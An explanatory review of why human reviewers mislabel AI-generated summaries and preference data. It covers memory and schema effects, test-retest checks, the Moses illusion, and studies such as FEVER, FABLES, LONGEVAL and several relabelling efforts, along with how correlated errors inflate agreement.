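Their best-known result comes from PluriHarms, which found that filtering out the most inconsistent reviewers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms used a different measure of inconsistency. In that study, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the spread of ratings within a theme by the spread in random groups of that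 person's ratings, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

This measure can penalise careful work. Someone who rates a mild prompt about cruelty to animals at 20 and a horrifying one at 95 will have a wide spread within the theme because the prompts differ in severity. The less consistent half of the raters gave lower harm ratings, so leaving them out pushes the verdict towards greater harm. But their lower ratings don't establish that their views were less real, and aren't evidence about whether they had forgotten anything.

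It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated, since the paper's appendix describes a simulation with majorities of five people. In that simulation, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, so some of the changes may come simply from asking different people.

For judgements about a source, there is a way to tell forgetting from indifference, which is to ask again with the source open. The table shows what one would expect:

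| At the first rating, the reviewer | Asked again from memory | Asked again with the report open |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the cleaner, chose Summary A, then forgot the detail | Could choose either | Chooses A |
| Misremembered a guard and chose Summary B | Probably chooses B again | Chooses A |
| Had no real preference between two equally faithful summaries | Could choose either | Could choose either |

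Reopening the report lets reviewers recover a forgotten judgement or correct a mistaken one, but it can't give them a preference they never had. A developer can deal with forgetting by making the source easier to consult. When reviewers have no preference, a "no difference" button would record that more accurately than a forced choice.

### Asking the same question twice

*Test-retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer when they see the same item again. Developers can use it to find reviewers who answer at random, but a reviewer who remembers the earlier answer can repeat it to save effort or avoid looking inconsistent, and will then seem to have a stable view.

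A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the share of repeated items on which the reviewer remembers the earlier answer and repeats it, and let *c* be how often they would give the same answer if they judged afresh. Then

observed consistency = m + (1 − m) × c

For a choice between two answers, a reviewer who guesses every time has a *c* of 50%. If they remember and repeat 36% of their guesses, their observed consistency is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 68%. This matches the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Reviewers who remembered nothing but picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time on each occasion would also be 68% consistent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so the consistency rate alone can't distinguish the two groups.

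Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each reviewer's items be repeats. To prevent direct recall, at least 20 other items should separate a repeat from the original, and the repeat should preferably appear in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. For more demanding work, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% of items after one or two weeks.

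Twenty items may be too short a gap between repeats. Reviewers comparing short answers could get through twenty in half an hour, and they see the whole item again, so they only have to recognise it. People can recognise the content of short texts for days. Wu's participants also kept some memory of their choices, since a third of their justifications after a swap matched the answer they had actually picked, but they gave those justifications only moments after choosing.

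A longer gap reduces this problem, but reviewers may change their standards over two weeks, or the developer may change the instructions. It would help to ask reviewers whether they remember each item and to calculate consistency separately for the items they don't remember. Swapping the left and right answers would stop reviewers from repeating a remembered position, but they could still recognize the answer they chose before.

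Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is also a small number for judging individuals. With 20 repeats, a reviewer who scores 70% could have a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so the test would catch someone who answers very erratically but could easily confuse a guesser with a fairly steady reviewer. It also can't catch a reviewer who is sure that a guard raised the alarm and chooses Summary B every time.

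## Checking a claim against its source

Opening the report is the obvious remedy for a bad memory of it, but checking a claim takes several steps, and reviewers draw on memory in all of them:

1. *Splitting the output into claims.* "A security guard noticed the smoke and raised the alarm before midnight" makes claims about a person, two actions and a time. Reviewers seldom write these out. They decide as they read which ones to look up, and it is easy to skip a detail that feels familiar.
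2. *Finding the passage.* The reviewer has to remember roughly where the report deals with the alarm, or think of a word to search for. Searching for "alarm" would lead to the cleaner. Searching for "guard" might lead to a guard who opened the gates for the fire engines, and a hurried reviewer could take that as confirmation.
3. *Comparing the claim with the passage.* Unless the summary and the report are side by side, the reviewer has to keep the claim in mind while moving from one to the other.
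4. *Deciding when to stop.* One sentence in the report can confirm the cleaner or rule out the guard. But a report that never mentions sirens won't state that there were none. A reviewer who has searched for sirens without success must either read all forty pages or trust their memory that the report doesn't mention them.

These demands are much lighter than remembering the whole report, but people still fail at them.

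### Missing a changed word

Patrick Sturt and colleagues, in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), tested how well people compare two texts they can't see at the same time. People read a short passage, saw a blank screen, read the passage again, and reported whether a word had changed. One passage mentioned "the man with the hat", and the second version replaced "hat" with either "cap" or "dog".

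Readers usually noticed the dog. Whether they noticed the cap depended partly on the sentence before it. They caught the change more often when everybody in the story was wondering *which* man got into trouble, a question the hat helped to answer, than when everybody was wondering what was going on. Psychologists say a word that answers such a question is in *focus*. Sturt's team concluded that readers take in a word's meaning only as precisely as they need to. Someone who has no reason to care about the hat may remember it only as something worn on the head.

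In a follow-up experiment, 32 students knew that they were looking for a changed word, and only half a second separated the two readings. The new word was always similar to the old one, such as "kitten" and "puppy". The students noticed 77.6% of the changes to words in focus and 65.6% of the others. When nothing had changed, they wrongly reported a change 15.6% and 20.8% of the time, respectively. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for words in focus and 1.2 for the rest, far better than guessing. Even so, they missed roughly a fifth to a third of the changes in text they had read seconds earlier.

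In a version with pairs of single sentences, people who read both sentences in their own language did better, noticing almost every change. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023) cites research in which readers noticed changes to full verbs more readily than changes to articles and auxiliary verbs. Yet a change to an auxiliary can alter the finding of a fire report, as when "the wiring may have caused the fire" becomes "the wiring had caused the fire".

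"Cleaner" and "guard" are closer in meaning than "hat" and "dog", though not as close as "hat" and "cap". A reviewer who opens the report to find out who raised the alarm should notice that it says "cleaner" and not "guard", but one who is checking the time of the alarm could easily miss this. Emphasis can also help. In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, readers were more likely to notice a changed word if it was in italics.

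### The Moses illusion

Readers can also miss a false detail when they know the truth. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson documented this *Moses illusion* in 1981, and *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates their results alongside two decades of later research. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which had only four such questions, people missed the false detail 52.3% of the time. When they had to judge statements true or false instead, which is closer to a reviewer's task, they missed it 26.5% of the time. The researchers checked that people knew the correct facts.

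The best-supported explanation, given in *The Moses illusion*, is that people first roughly match the question to what they know, and inspect the wording closely only if something seems wrong. They overlook the substitution of Moses for Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears.

The situation can also make a false detail seem to fit. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. When it was a plane crash, 26% to 46% of people, depending on the wording, pointed out that one doesn't bury survivors, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash, presumably because a bicycle crash doesn't bring burials to mind. Similarly, a warehouse fire at night may bring a guard to mind, making a false detail about the guard easier to miss.

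Büttner's table also covers attempts to reduce the illusion:

| What the researchers did | False details missed otherwise | False details missed with this change |
|---|---|---|
| Put the false word in focus, as in "It was Moses who...", instead of another word | 34.1% | 9.2% |
| Underlined and capitalised the false word instead of another word | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| Stressed accuracy, instead of giving speed and accuracy equal weight | 32.9% | 18.3% |
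| Had people memorise the true facts beforehand | 40% | 34% |

The memorising experiment is the most relevant to someone who has just read the source. After memorising, people answered faster and had fewer questions they couldn't answer, but according to Büttner they were no better at detecting the false details. A reviewer could therefore remember the cleaner in the source perfectly well and still not notice the guard in the claim.

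People miss more errors when they do two things at once. Those who only had to watch for false details found 62% of them, while those who also had to answer the questions found 40%. Some of this gap may reflect how willing people were to call a question faulty. Still, reviewers who judge clarity, tone and completeness while checking facts also divide their attention, so a separate reading for faithfulness would probably catch more errors.

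Slowing people down can cause other errors. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that a hard-to-read typeface helped people notice false details but also made them less likely to answer sound questions correctly. The miss rates in all of these experiments may not apply to reviewers, because the experiments tested general knowledge and most reviewers know that finding errors is part of their job.

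### Finding the evidence in Wikipedia

The largest studies of how people check claims come from *fact verification*, where researchers build datasets to train and test software that compares claims with documents. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 short claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators altered many of the claims, for example by replacing one person or thing with another.

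In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. The screen showed them the introduction to that page and to the pages it linked to, and they could add others. If they labelled a claim supported or refuted, they had to select the sentences that justified their answer. The researchers set no strict time limit but advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

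The researchers also asked annotators to set aside their own knowledge. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. Someone who knows how warehouses usually work must likewise set that knowledge aside when checking whether a claim is faithful to its source.

Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, with a kappa of 0.68. Annotators for an earlier dataset reached 0.7 on a simpler task, in which they received the evidence along with the claim. Having to find the evidence may therefore have done little to lower agreement, although kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable.

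The researchers gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, with no suggested time limit, to find out how much evidence the ordinary annotators had missed. The experts searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could count as evidence. They agreed with 95.4% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had chosen, but those annotators had found only 72.4% of the experts' sentences.

That shortfall overstates the problem, because it came mostly from claims with far more evidence than they needed. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about particular films, when one would have been enough. When the researchers checked 227 claims themselves, they found only four wrong labels.

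Missing a sentence does more harm when it is the only one that settles the claim. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a later check of 618 claims. It found 87 claims that had been marked as lacking enough information but could be settled, and only three that had been wrongly marked as supported or refuted. The sample favoured claims that software had got wrong, so these numbers are not general error rates. But they suggest that annotators' mistakes came mainly from stopping the search too early, and much less from misreading what they found.

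FEVER's claims averaged about nine words, and most could be checked against a single page. *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER, also describes another collection, later than FEVER, of 26,000 claims that require *multi-hop reasoning*. This means combining several pieces of evidence, which puts more strain on memory. Suppose the fire report listed a Mrs Hale among the cleaning staff on page 3, but said only on page 12 that Mrs Hale raised the alarm. A reviewer who found page 12 would still have to remember page 3, or realise they needed to search for her name.

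### Readers who already knew the book

Most projects can't afford to pay people to read a whole book just to check a summary. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Together they covered 26 books averaging roughly 90,000 words. Five AI models summarised each book, and one of them, GPT-4, also split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted the book as evidence.

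This is the closest natural case of judging from memory, although the readers could also consult the book's full text, which was on the screen beside the claims and searchable by keyword. But according to the instructions, they should not need to reread the book to assess most claims. The work took about 11 hours per book, or a little over five minutes per claim, including time spent on quotations and comments.

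For two of the books, the researchers found a second person who had read them. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa is much lower because the readers judged about 77% of all claims faithful, so two people would often agree by chance.

The readers were also consistent with themselves. In five of the books, the researchers found 46 claims that appeared with the same meaning in both the first and last summaries, and the readers gave all 46 the same label both times. This makes careless clicking unlikely but doesn't rule out consistent mistakes. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the labels were wrong.

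One annotator said they could tell "right away" whether a claim was true but struggled to find a quotation for abstract claims, such as that a book grapples with the scars of colonialism. That confidence is reasonable for a theme, since gist memory is well suited to judging what a book is about and no single sentence would prove the theme. Confidence about a detail, such as who raised an alarm, deserves less trust. If a reviewer can't find a quotation, the claim may be a theme that runs through the whole book, or it may be a detail that the reviewer only thinks they read.

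A quotation can also be hard to find when the event in a claim never happened. One summary said that a character called Patricia confronts June over a stolen manuscript. The reader rejected this because Patricia never confronts June, but no passage in the novel says so directly. The published data do not show whether the reader relied on memory, searched the scenes with Patricia in them, or did both. Readers fully supported their reasoning with quotations for only a little over half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed.

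The readers also reported missing material in 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model that wrote them. More often than not, the missing material included a key event. People who have read a whole book can evidently recall enough to notice large omissions without prompting, although the researchers acknowledge that the readers did not list every omission.

### Were the models' errors plausible?

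These data also bear on the premise that models make the kind of error memory misses. Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject. The table pairs their figures with some of the examples they give:

| Subject of the claim | Share | What the summary claimed | What the reader objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's situation, traits or relationships | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father pays bribes to get him his dream job |
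| An event | 31.5% | Alex attends a gathering at Victor's house | The gathering is at Helen's house |
| A cause or effect | 11.2% | A violent ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly |
| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story jumps about in time | It is largely told in order |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Justine feels guilty about Amy's death | She does not |

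Most of these would sound right to someone with only a general memory of the book. Fathers in novels often want their sons to join the family business, and people often feel guilty after a death. Replacing Helen's house with Victor's is much like replacing a cleaner with a guard. Refuting half of the unfaithful claims also took more than one step of reasoning, so finding a single sentence would not have been enough.

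Some errors were so implausible that even a reader who barely remembered the book could catch them. One summary twice gave the book the wrong title. Another focused on themes of the digital age, though the story isn't set in the modern world, apparently because the author's social media accounts appear at the end of the book.

The researchers classified the claims by subject and did not measure how plausible they were, so the examples are only suggestive. The table also omits errors the readers missed, because they would have marked those claims as faithful. If plausible errors are the hardest to notice, they were probably more common than the table shows. Still, readers did catch the errors in the table, so people who know a source well and can search it do catch many plausible mistakes. The summaries date from February 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. It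 is less clear whether the mix of errors has changed.

### One clause at a time

A reviewer who gives a whole summary one score may never consider the claim about the guard separately. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found in *LONGEVAL* that in 37 of 44 papers that used people to evaluate long summaries, the reviewers judged the whole summary at once.

The researchers compared this method with a finer one, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people judged whether the source supported each clause, and the score for a summary was

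faithfulness = supported clauses / all clauses

When annotators judged summaries clause by clause instead of rating them whole, the standard deviation between their scores on a 100-point scale was lower. It fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of the biomedical articles. Different people did the two kinds of rating, so splitting the summaries into clauses may not account for the whole difference.

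Closer agreement on scores also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers caught more errors. Suppose two reviewers notice the mistake about the guard in a summary of ten clauses. Asked for an overall score, one might give 60 and the other 90, because they disagree about how serious the mistake is. If they judged each clause separately, both would give 90, since this method removes much of the disagreement about severity. But a third reviewer who missed the mistake would give 100, only ten points away.

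A test with planted errors gives a better idea of accuracy. The researchers altered 50 clauses in summaries of the stories by swapping names or adding negations, and adjusted the surrounding text to match. They mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses. Annotators who had the story open judged 93% of the clauses correctly. This is encouraging because swapping a name is an error much like swapping one cleaner for another.

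The result depends heavily on who checks the claim. In a screening test with similar planted errors, freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 62%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Judging every clause is slow, so the researchers also tried judging a random half of the clauses in each summary. This ranked the summaries in much the same order as judging them in full. Checking half suits a developer who wants to compare models, but if a summary's only error is the guard, the reviewer has an even chance of not checking it.

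### Time limits and opening the source

In the test with planted errors, the median time per clause was 41 seconds, but almost two minutes for the first five clauses. Annotators evidently got to know the story as they worked. They may have become quicker at finding the right passage, or looked up fewer clauses and trusted their memory more. It's impossible to tell which from the times alone.

Five of the annotators answered questions about how they worked. Four used keyword searches while judging, and the fifth did so only for the biomedical articles. They searched for words in the clause, for synonyms, and for other words they remembered from the story. One annotator could often read a clause and remember that it was correct, then use highlighted passages to find the right place or refresh their memory of the details. Almost all thought they had to read the whole source first. They searched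 most thoroughly before marking a clause as incorrect.

For these annotators, then, remembering often came first and searching second, so a false clause that felt right may have had only a brief search, or none. For errors that reviewers don't recognise from memory,

share caught = share looked up × share caught when looked up

If looking up an error catches it roughly 93% of the time, reviewers who look up half of these errors will catch about 47% of them, and reviewers who look up 90% will catch about 84%. Better searching can add little to either figure, so the catch rate depends mainly on how often reviewers look things up.

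The time available puts a limit on that:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| FEVER, one claim | No more than 2 to 3 minutes advised |
| FABLES, one claim from a book already read | A little over 5 minutes on average |
| LONGEVAL, one clause from a story | 41 seconds (median) |
| LONGEVAL, one whole summary of a biomedical article | 5 minutes suggested, after 15 minutes with the article |

At 41 seconds each, a reviewer could check about seven clauses in five minutes. The biomedical summaries averaged 205 words, so if a clause runs to about ten words, a full check would take nearly 14 minutes. Reviewers who kept to the suggested five minutes would have had to judge most clauses from memory or not consider them individually. This is only an estimate, but it supports fairly well the premise that reviewers judge some claims from memory even when the source is available.

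Neither Krishna and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report how often people reopened the source. The readers in FABLES supplied evidence for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims, so they must have gone back to the book for nearly all of them, but they may have made up their minds before they looked. A reviewer who only has to click on the better of two answers doesn't need to quote the source, so they can choose without reopening it.

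## Why reviewers can agree and still be wrong

Developers who worry about wrong labels usually give some items to several reviewers and compare the answers. This exposes mistakes that only one person makes. But if several reviewers don't check the source and all make the same mistake, their answers match, and nothing in the data marks the label as doubtful.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions that have right answers, such as whether a summary is faithful to the fire report. Each reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are independent, and if *r* is 1, they always err on the same items.

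1. Both are wrong with probability e² + r × e(1 − e).
2. Exactly one is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e)(1 − r).
3. They disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so

agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

With an error rate of 20%, this gives:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Two reviewers agree | Each reviewer is wrong | A majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 20% | 15.2% |
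| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The 15.2% figure is calculated by assuming that the three reviewers succeed or fail together on half of the items and independently on the rest. As their errors become more alike, they agree more often, but no reviewer becomes more accurate and the majority vote gets worse. A developer who chose the team that agreed most would get the least accurate majority vote of these teams.

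This can happen without reviewers talking to each other if some items mislead nearly everyone. Suppose a batch has 100 claims, and reviewers have a 5% chance of getting each of the first 80 wrong. The other 20 are like the guard, and reviewers have an 80% chance of getting each of those wrong because they expect the false version. The average error rate is still 20%, but *r* is now about 0.56. Two reviewers agree on 86% of the claims, and a majority of three is wrong on 18.5%.

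This is why shared schemas would raise *r*. People have very similar ideas of what happens in a restaurant or at a warehouse fire, so they tend to replace a forgotten detail with the same thing. Reading the same false summary could raise *r* further, since students who read the same false account of an event made the same false additions more often than expected by chance.

A yes-or-no question can also lead reviewers with different false memories to give the same label. If one reviewer remembers a guard raising the alarm and another remembers a neighbour, both will mark Summary A wrong for saying the cleaner did.

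Working conditions are another possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change what reviewers prefer, for example by making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no measurements yet. But their arithmetic applies to any error that reviewers share. If reviewers work in groups of *n*, and judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

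effective number of reviewers = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 reviewers provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. This makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas a one-sided shift in reviewers' answers does. For example, if stress affects 20% of the labels and makes reviewers 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it moves by 3 points. Collecting more labels won't remove that shift, even if every reviewer works independently.

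### Agreement in preference data

Most published agreement figures come from people choosing between whole answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports some of the earliest, from work by Ziegler and colleagues in which people compared four outputs at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives figures for the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour per comparison on average. In *SHARD* (2026), crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers. In *MKA* (2026), by contrast, experts judged AI-written work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria.

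| What people judged | Year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four outputs compared at once (Ziegler and colleagues) | 2020 | 60% between researchers; 38% or 46% between researchers and paid reviewers; 25% expected by chance |
| The better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2020 | 72% between paid reviewers |
| Answers to general requests (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 72.6% between reviewers who labelled training data; 77.3% in a separate group |
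| The better piece of professional work (*GDPval*) | 2025 | 71% between experts |
| The more helpful answer (*SHARD*) | 2026 | Kappa of 0.48 |
| Single pass-or-fail criteria (*MKA*) | 2026 | 99.8% between experts |

People agree only moderately about which answer is better overall, even when they are experts with plenty of time, but they agree almost perfectly on narrow criteria. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how people weigh different qualities. Near-perfect agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because if all three raters misremember a detail in the same way, their judgments still count toward the 99.8% agreement.

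Some datasets have high agreement partly because their makers removed disagreement. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, started with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. They clarified the guidelines, sent items with large disagreements to two more reviewers, and kept the three ratings closest together. Their vendor also removed ratings from people who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped the items on which reviewers still differed widely. By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used similar filters on a set of over 40,000 comparisons and reported a kappa of 0.890.

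Clearer guidelines probably account for some of the improvement, but keeping only the ratings closest to each other raises agreement whether or not those ratings are right. With five yes-or-no votes, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even if everyone voted at random. The effect is weaker on the graded scales these datasets used.

These filters can also remove correct answers when most reviewers share an error. If four reviewers answer "guard" from memory and the fifth looks up the correct answer, "cleaner", keeping the three closest votes discards the only correct one. A reviewer who regularly checks the source could even look unreliable.

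Stiennon and colleagues measured how much extra reviewers help. On comparisons that several people had labelled, a single reviewer agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the reviewers' errors were independent, the majority should have reached about 81%. The shortfall might mean that reviewers shared some errors.

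But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so they must have been wrong sometimes too. Suppose that each researcher was wrong on 16% of comparisons and each reviewer on 18%, and that their errors were independent. One reviewer would then agree with a researcher about 72% of the time, and a majority of three would do so about 78% of the time. Those figures are close to the observed 72% and 77%, even without any shared errors. Without an independent set of correct answers, we can't tell which explanation is right.

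### What low agreement can and cannot mean

If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, one of any two reviewers who disagree on it must be wrong. Two reviewers who disagree on 28% of such questions must therefore have an average error rate of at least 14%. The disagreement rate gives only a minimum for the error rate, because it doesn't count the questions on which both reviewers are wrong.

Many preference questions have no single right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found sensible reasons for many of them, such as different tastes in format or different views on when a chatbot should refuse. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also warns against treating disagreement as measurement error when it may reflect ambiguous wording or differing values. Low agreement on which answer is better is therefore weak evidence of memory errors.

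Kappa can also be low when reviewers agree on nearly everything. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), in which experts judged whether legal citations supported the points they were attached to, reports a kappa of −0.07 for one set. A measure less affected by lopsided answers gave 0.85 for the same set. If two reviewers check ten summaries and each fails a different one, they agree on 80% of them, slightly less than the 82% expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.11.

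Comparing only the totals can hide changes in how individual conversations were labelled. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) labelled 400 chatbot conversations a second time. The two rounds put 184 and 183 of them in the "unhelpful" category, and the totals for the other categories were also close. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50, so many individual conversations must have changed category.

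Finding out whether reviewers are right as well as consistent requires comparing their labels with something other than each other's. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) argues that comparing a dataset's labels with other valid annotations of related concepts is nearly impossible at present, because dataset creators rarely check first that the labels cover the concept they are meant to measure. A more direct approach is to return to the sources and relabel some of the items.

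### When people check the labels again

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked labels from four datasets in which each label records whether one text is consistent with another. They had a group of AI models label 160 examples from each dataset. Wherever the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either answer, then discussed any cases on which they differed.

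| Dataset | Type of text | Labels the AI models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against evidence | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The experts upheld the original label in more than half of the disputes, so a model's disagreement with a label was not by itself good evidence of an error. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

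The experts could make mistakes too. They agreed on 75.7% of examples before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. If their errors were independent and every question had a right answer, 75.7% agreement would mean that each expert was wrong about 14% of the time when working alone. Discussion should have corrected many of those errors, but perhaps not all.

There may also be errors among the labels that the models accepted, since the experts didn't re-examine those. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its makers looked for wrong answers only where one AI system had confidently disagreed with the answer key, and they acknowledge that the overall error rate is unknown. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which concerns images, AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found without seeing the original labels,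 and almost all of them in one set of pictures.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of reviewers apparently agreeing on a wrong answer. They rechecked two sets of news summaries for *hallucinations*, statements the news article did not support. In one set, SummEval, three experts had scored each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5, and a summary counted as consistent only if all three gave it a 5.

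The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the summaries. Two adjudicators reviewed the first 100 cases in which the models and the label did not all match. In 34 of these, all three experts had given a perfect score but both models found a hallucination, and the adjudicators sided with the models in all 34. If the other disputes were similar, about 80 of the roughly 1,300 summaries with perfect scores would contain an error.

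When two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of cases in SummEval and 71% in the other set. These figures cover both summaries in which only the models found an error and summaries in which only the original label marked one.

Reviewers who find one error may overlook others. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) started from a dataset in which reviewers had explained in writing what was wrong with each faulty summary. The explanations often left errors out. After an AI model suggested further errors and the researchers accepted or rejected them, the number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the dataset listed as consistent, 128 contained at least one error.

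For example, one summary of a darts final called the losing player Australian. The article didn't give the player's nationality, but the original reviewer's explanation had not mentioned this.

These studies concern evaluation datasets. For training labels, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that an AI critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Preference labels are harder to check because many have no right answer. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people relabelled comparisons from an Anthropic dataset without seeing the original choices. The paper looked in particular for biases towards long answers and answers that flatter the user, and concluded that reviewer biases are not uncommon in that dataset.

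*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's output, 25% of one preference dataset and 20% of another. Models trained on the reversed labels did better, though the gain was under one percentage point on the second dataset, which consisted of summaries. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, but it doesn't show which individual labels were wrong.

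### When the AI is wrong, or merely persuasive

Atasoy's adjudicators were not blind, because they saw the original label, each model's explanation, and the exact words the model had flagged as unsupported. A well-written explanation might have persuaded them of an error they would not otherwise have accepted. When the adjudicators could not settle a case, the researchers took a majority of five labels. Two of those labels came from the models, so the models' own output helped decide whether the models were right.

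The adjudicators didn't always accept the models' answers. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original label, they agreed with it in 8% of cases in one set and 30% in the other. But in these cases GPT-5 Mini had usually found no error in the summary, and the adjudicators tended to prefer whichever answer claimed there was one. A model can support a claimed error by citing particular words, but it has no comparable evidence to cite when it finds no error. The results could therefore reflect either good judgement or a readiness to see errors once a model had pointed to them.

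Blind relabelling, which Nahum and colleagues used, avoids this problem. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also used it, at least in part. The people who corrected its two datasets of logic problems could not see the outputs of the models that the researchers later evaluated.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (October 2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers to general questions. The human labels recorded whether each answer was factually correct. Two people independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven AI judges labelled all 900, using prompts that defined hallucination in different ways.

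When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, the judges mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinations. Among 300 answers from one model, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 and missed no real errors. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17 real errors. Changing the prompt affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, so a capable judge doesn't always misread the criterion this way.

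If two AI judges misapply a criterion in the same way, their errors are correlated, like those of two people who both remember a guard, and they will agree with each other even when a human's different label is correct. This particularly weakens Atasoy's results, because the adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination. The problem is smaller when everyone has agreed to check faithfulness, since a detail that the source doesn't support then counts as an error even if it is true.

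AI models can also miss that sort of detail. The four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, all from 2024, most often overlooked additions that were true but absent from the source. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of them. It had apparently missed the true details because they matched facts it had already learned. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date, but the result shows how a human reviewer and an AI checker could miss the same additions.

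### Does memory explain the errors?

None of these studies recorded whether the original reviewers relied on memory, so their results don't show how many of the errors came from it. Other explanations are at least as plausible. They predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Where errors should occur | How reviewers should compare | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Details that fit expectations, especially in long sources or after a delay | They often make the same mistake | Rereading the relevant passage |
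| Inattention | Anywhere, including obvious errors, and more often when people hurry | Their mistakes are scattered | More time, or fewer tasks at once |
| Vague guidelines | Borderline cases, such as true details that the source omits | They split according to how they read the rules | A clearer definition |
| Lack of expertise | Technical material | Experts agree with one another more than with novices | Better-qualified reviewers |
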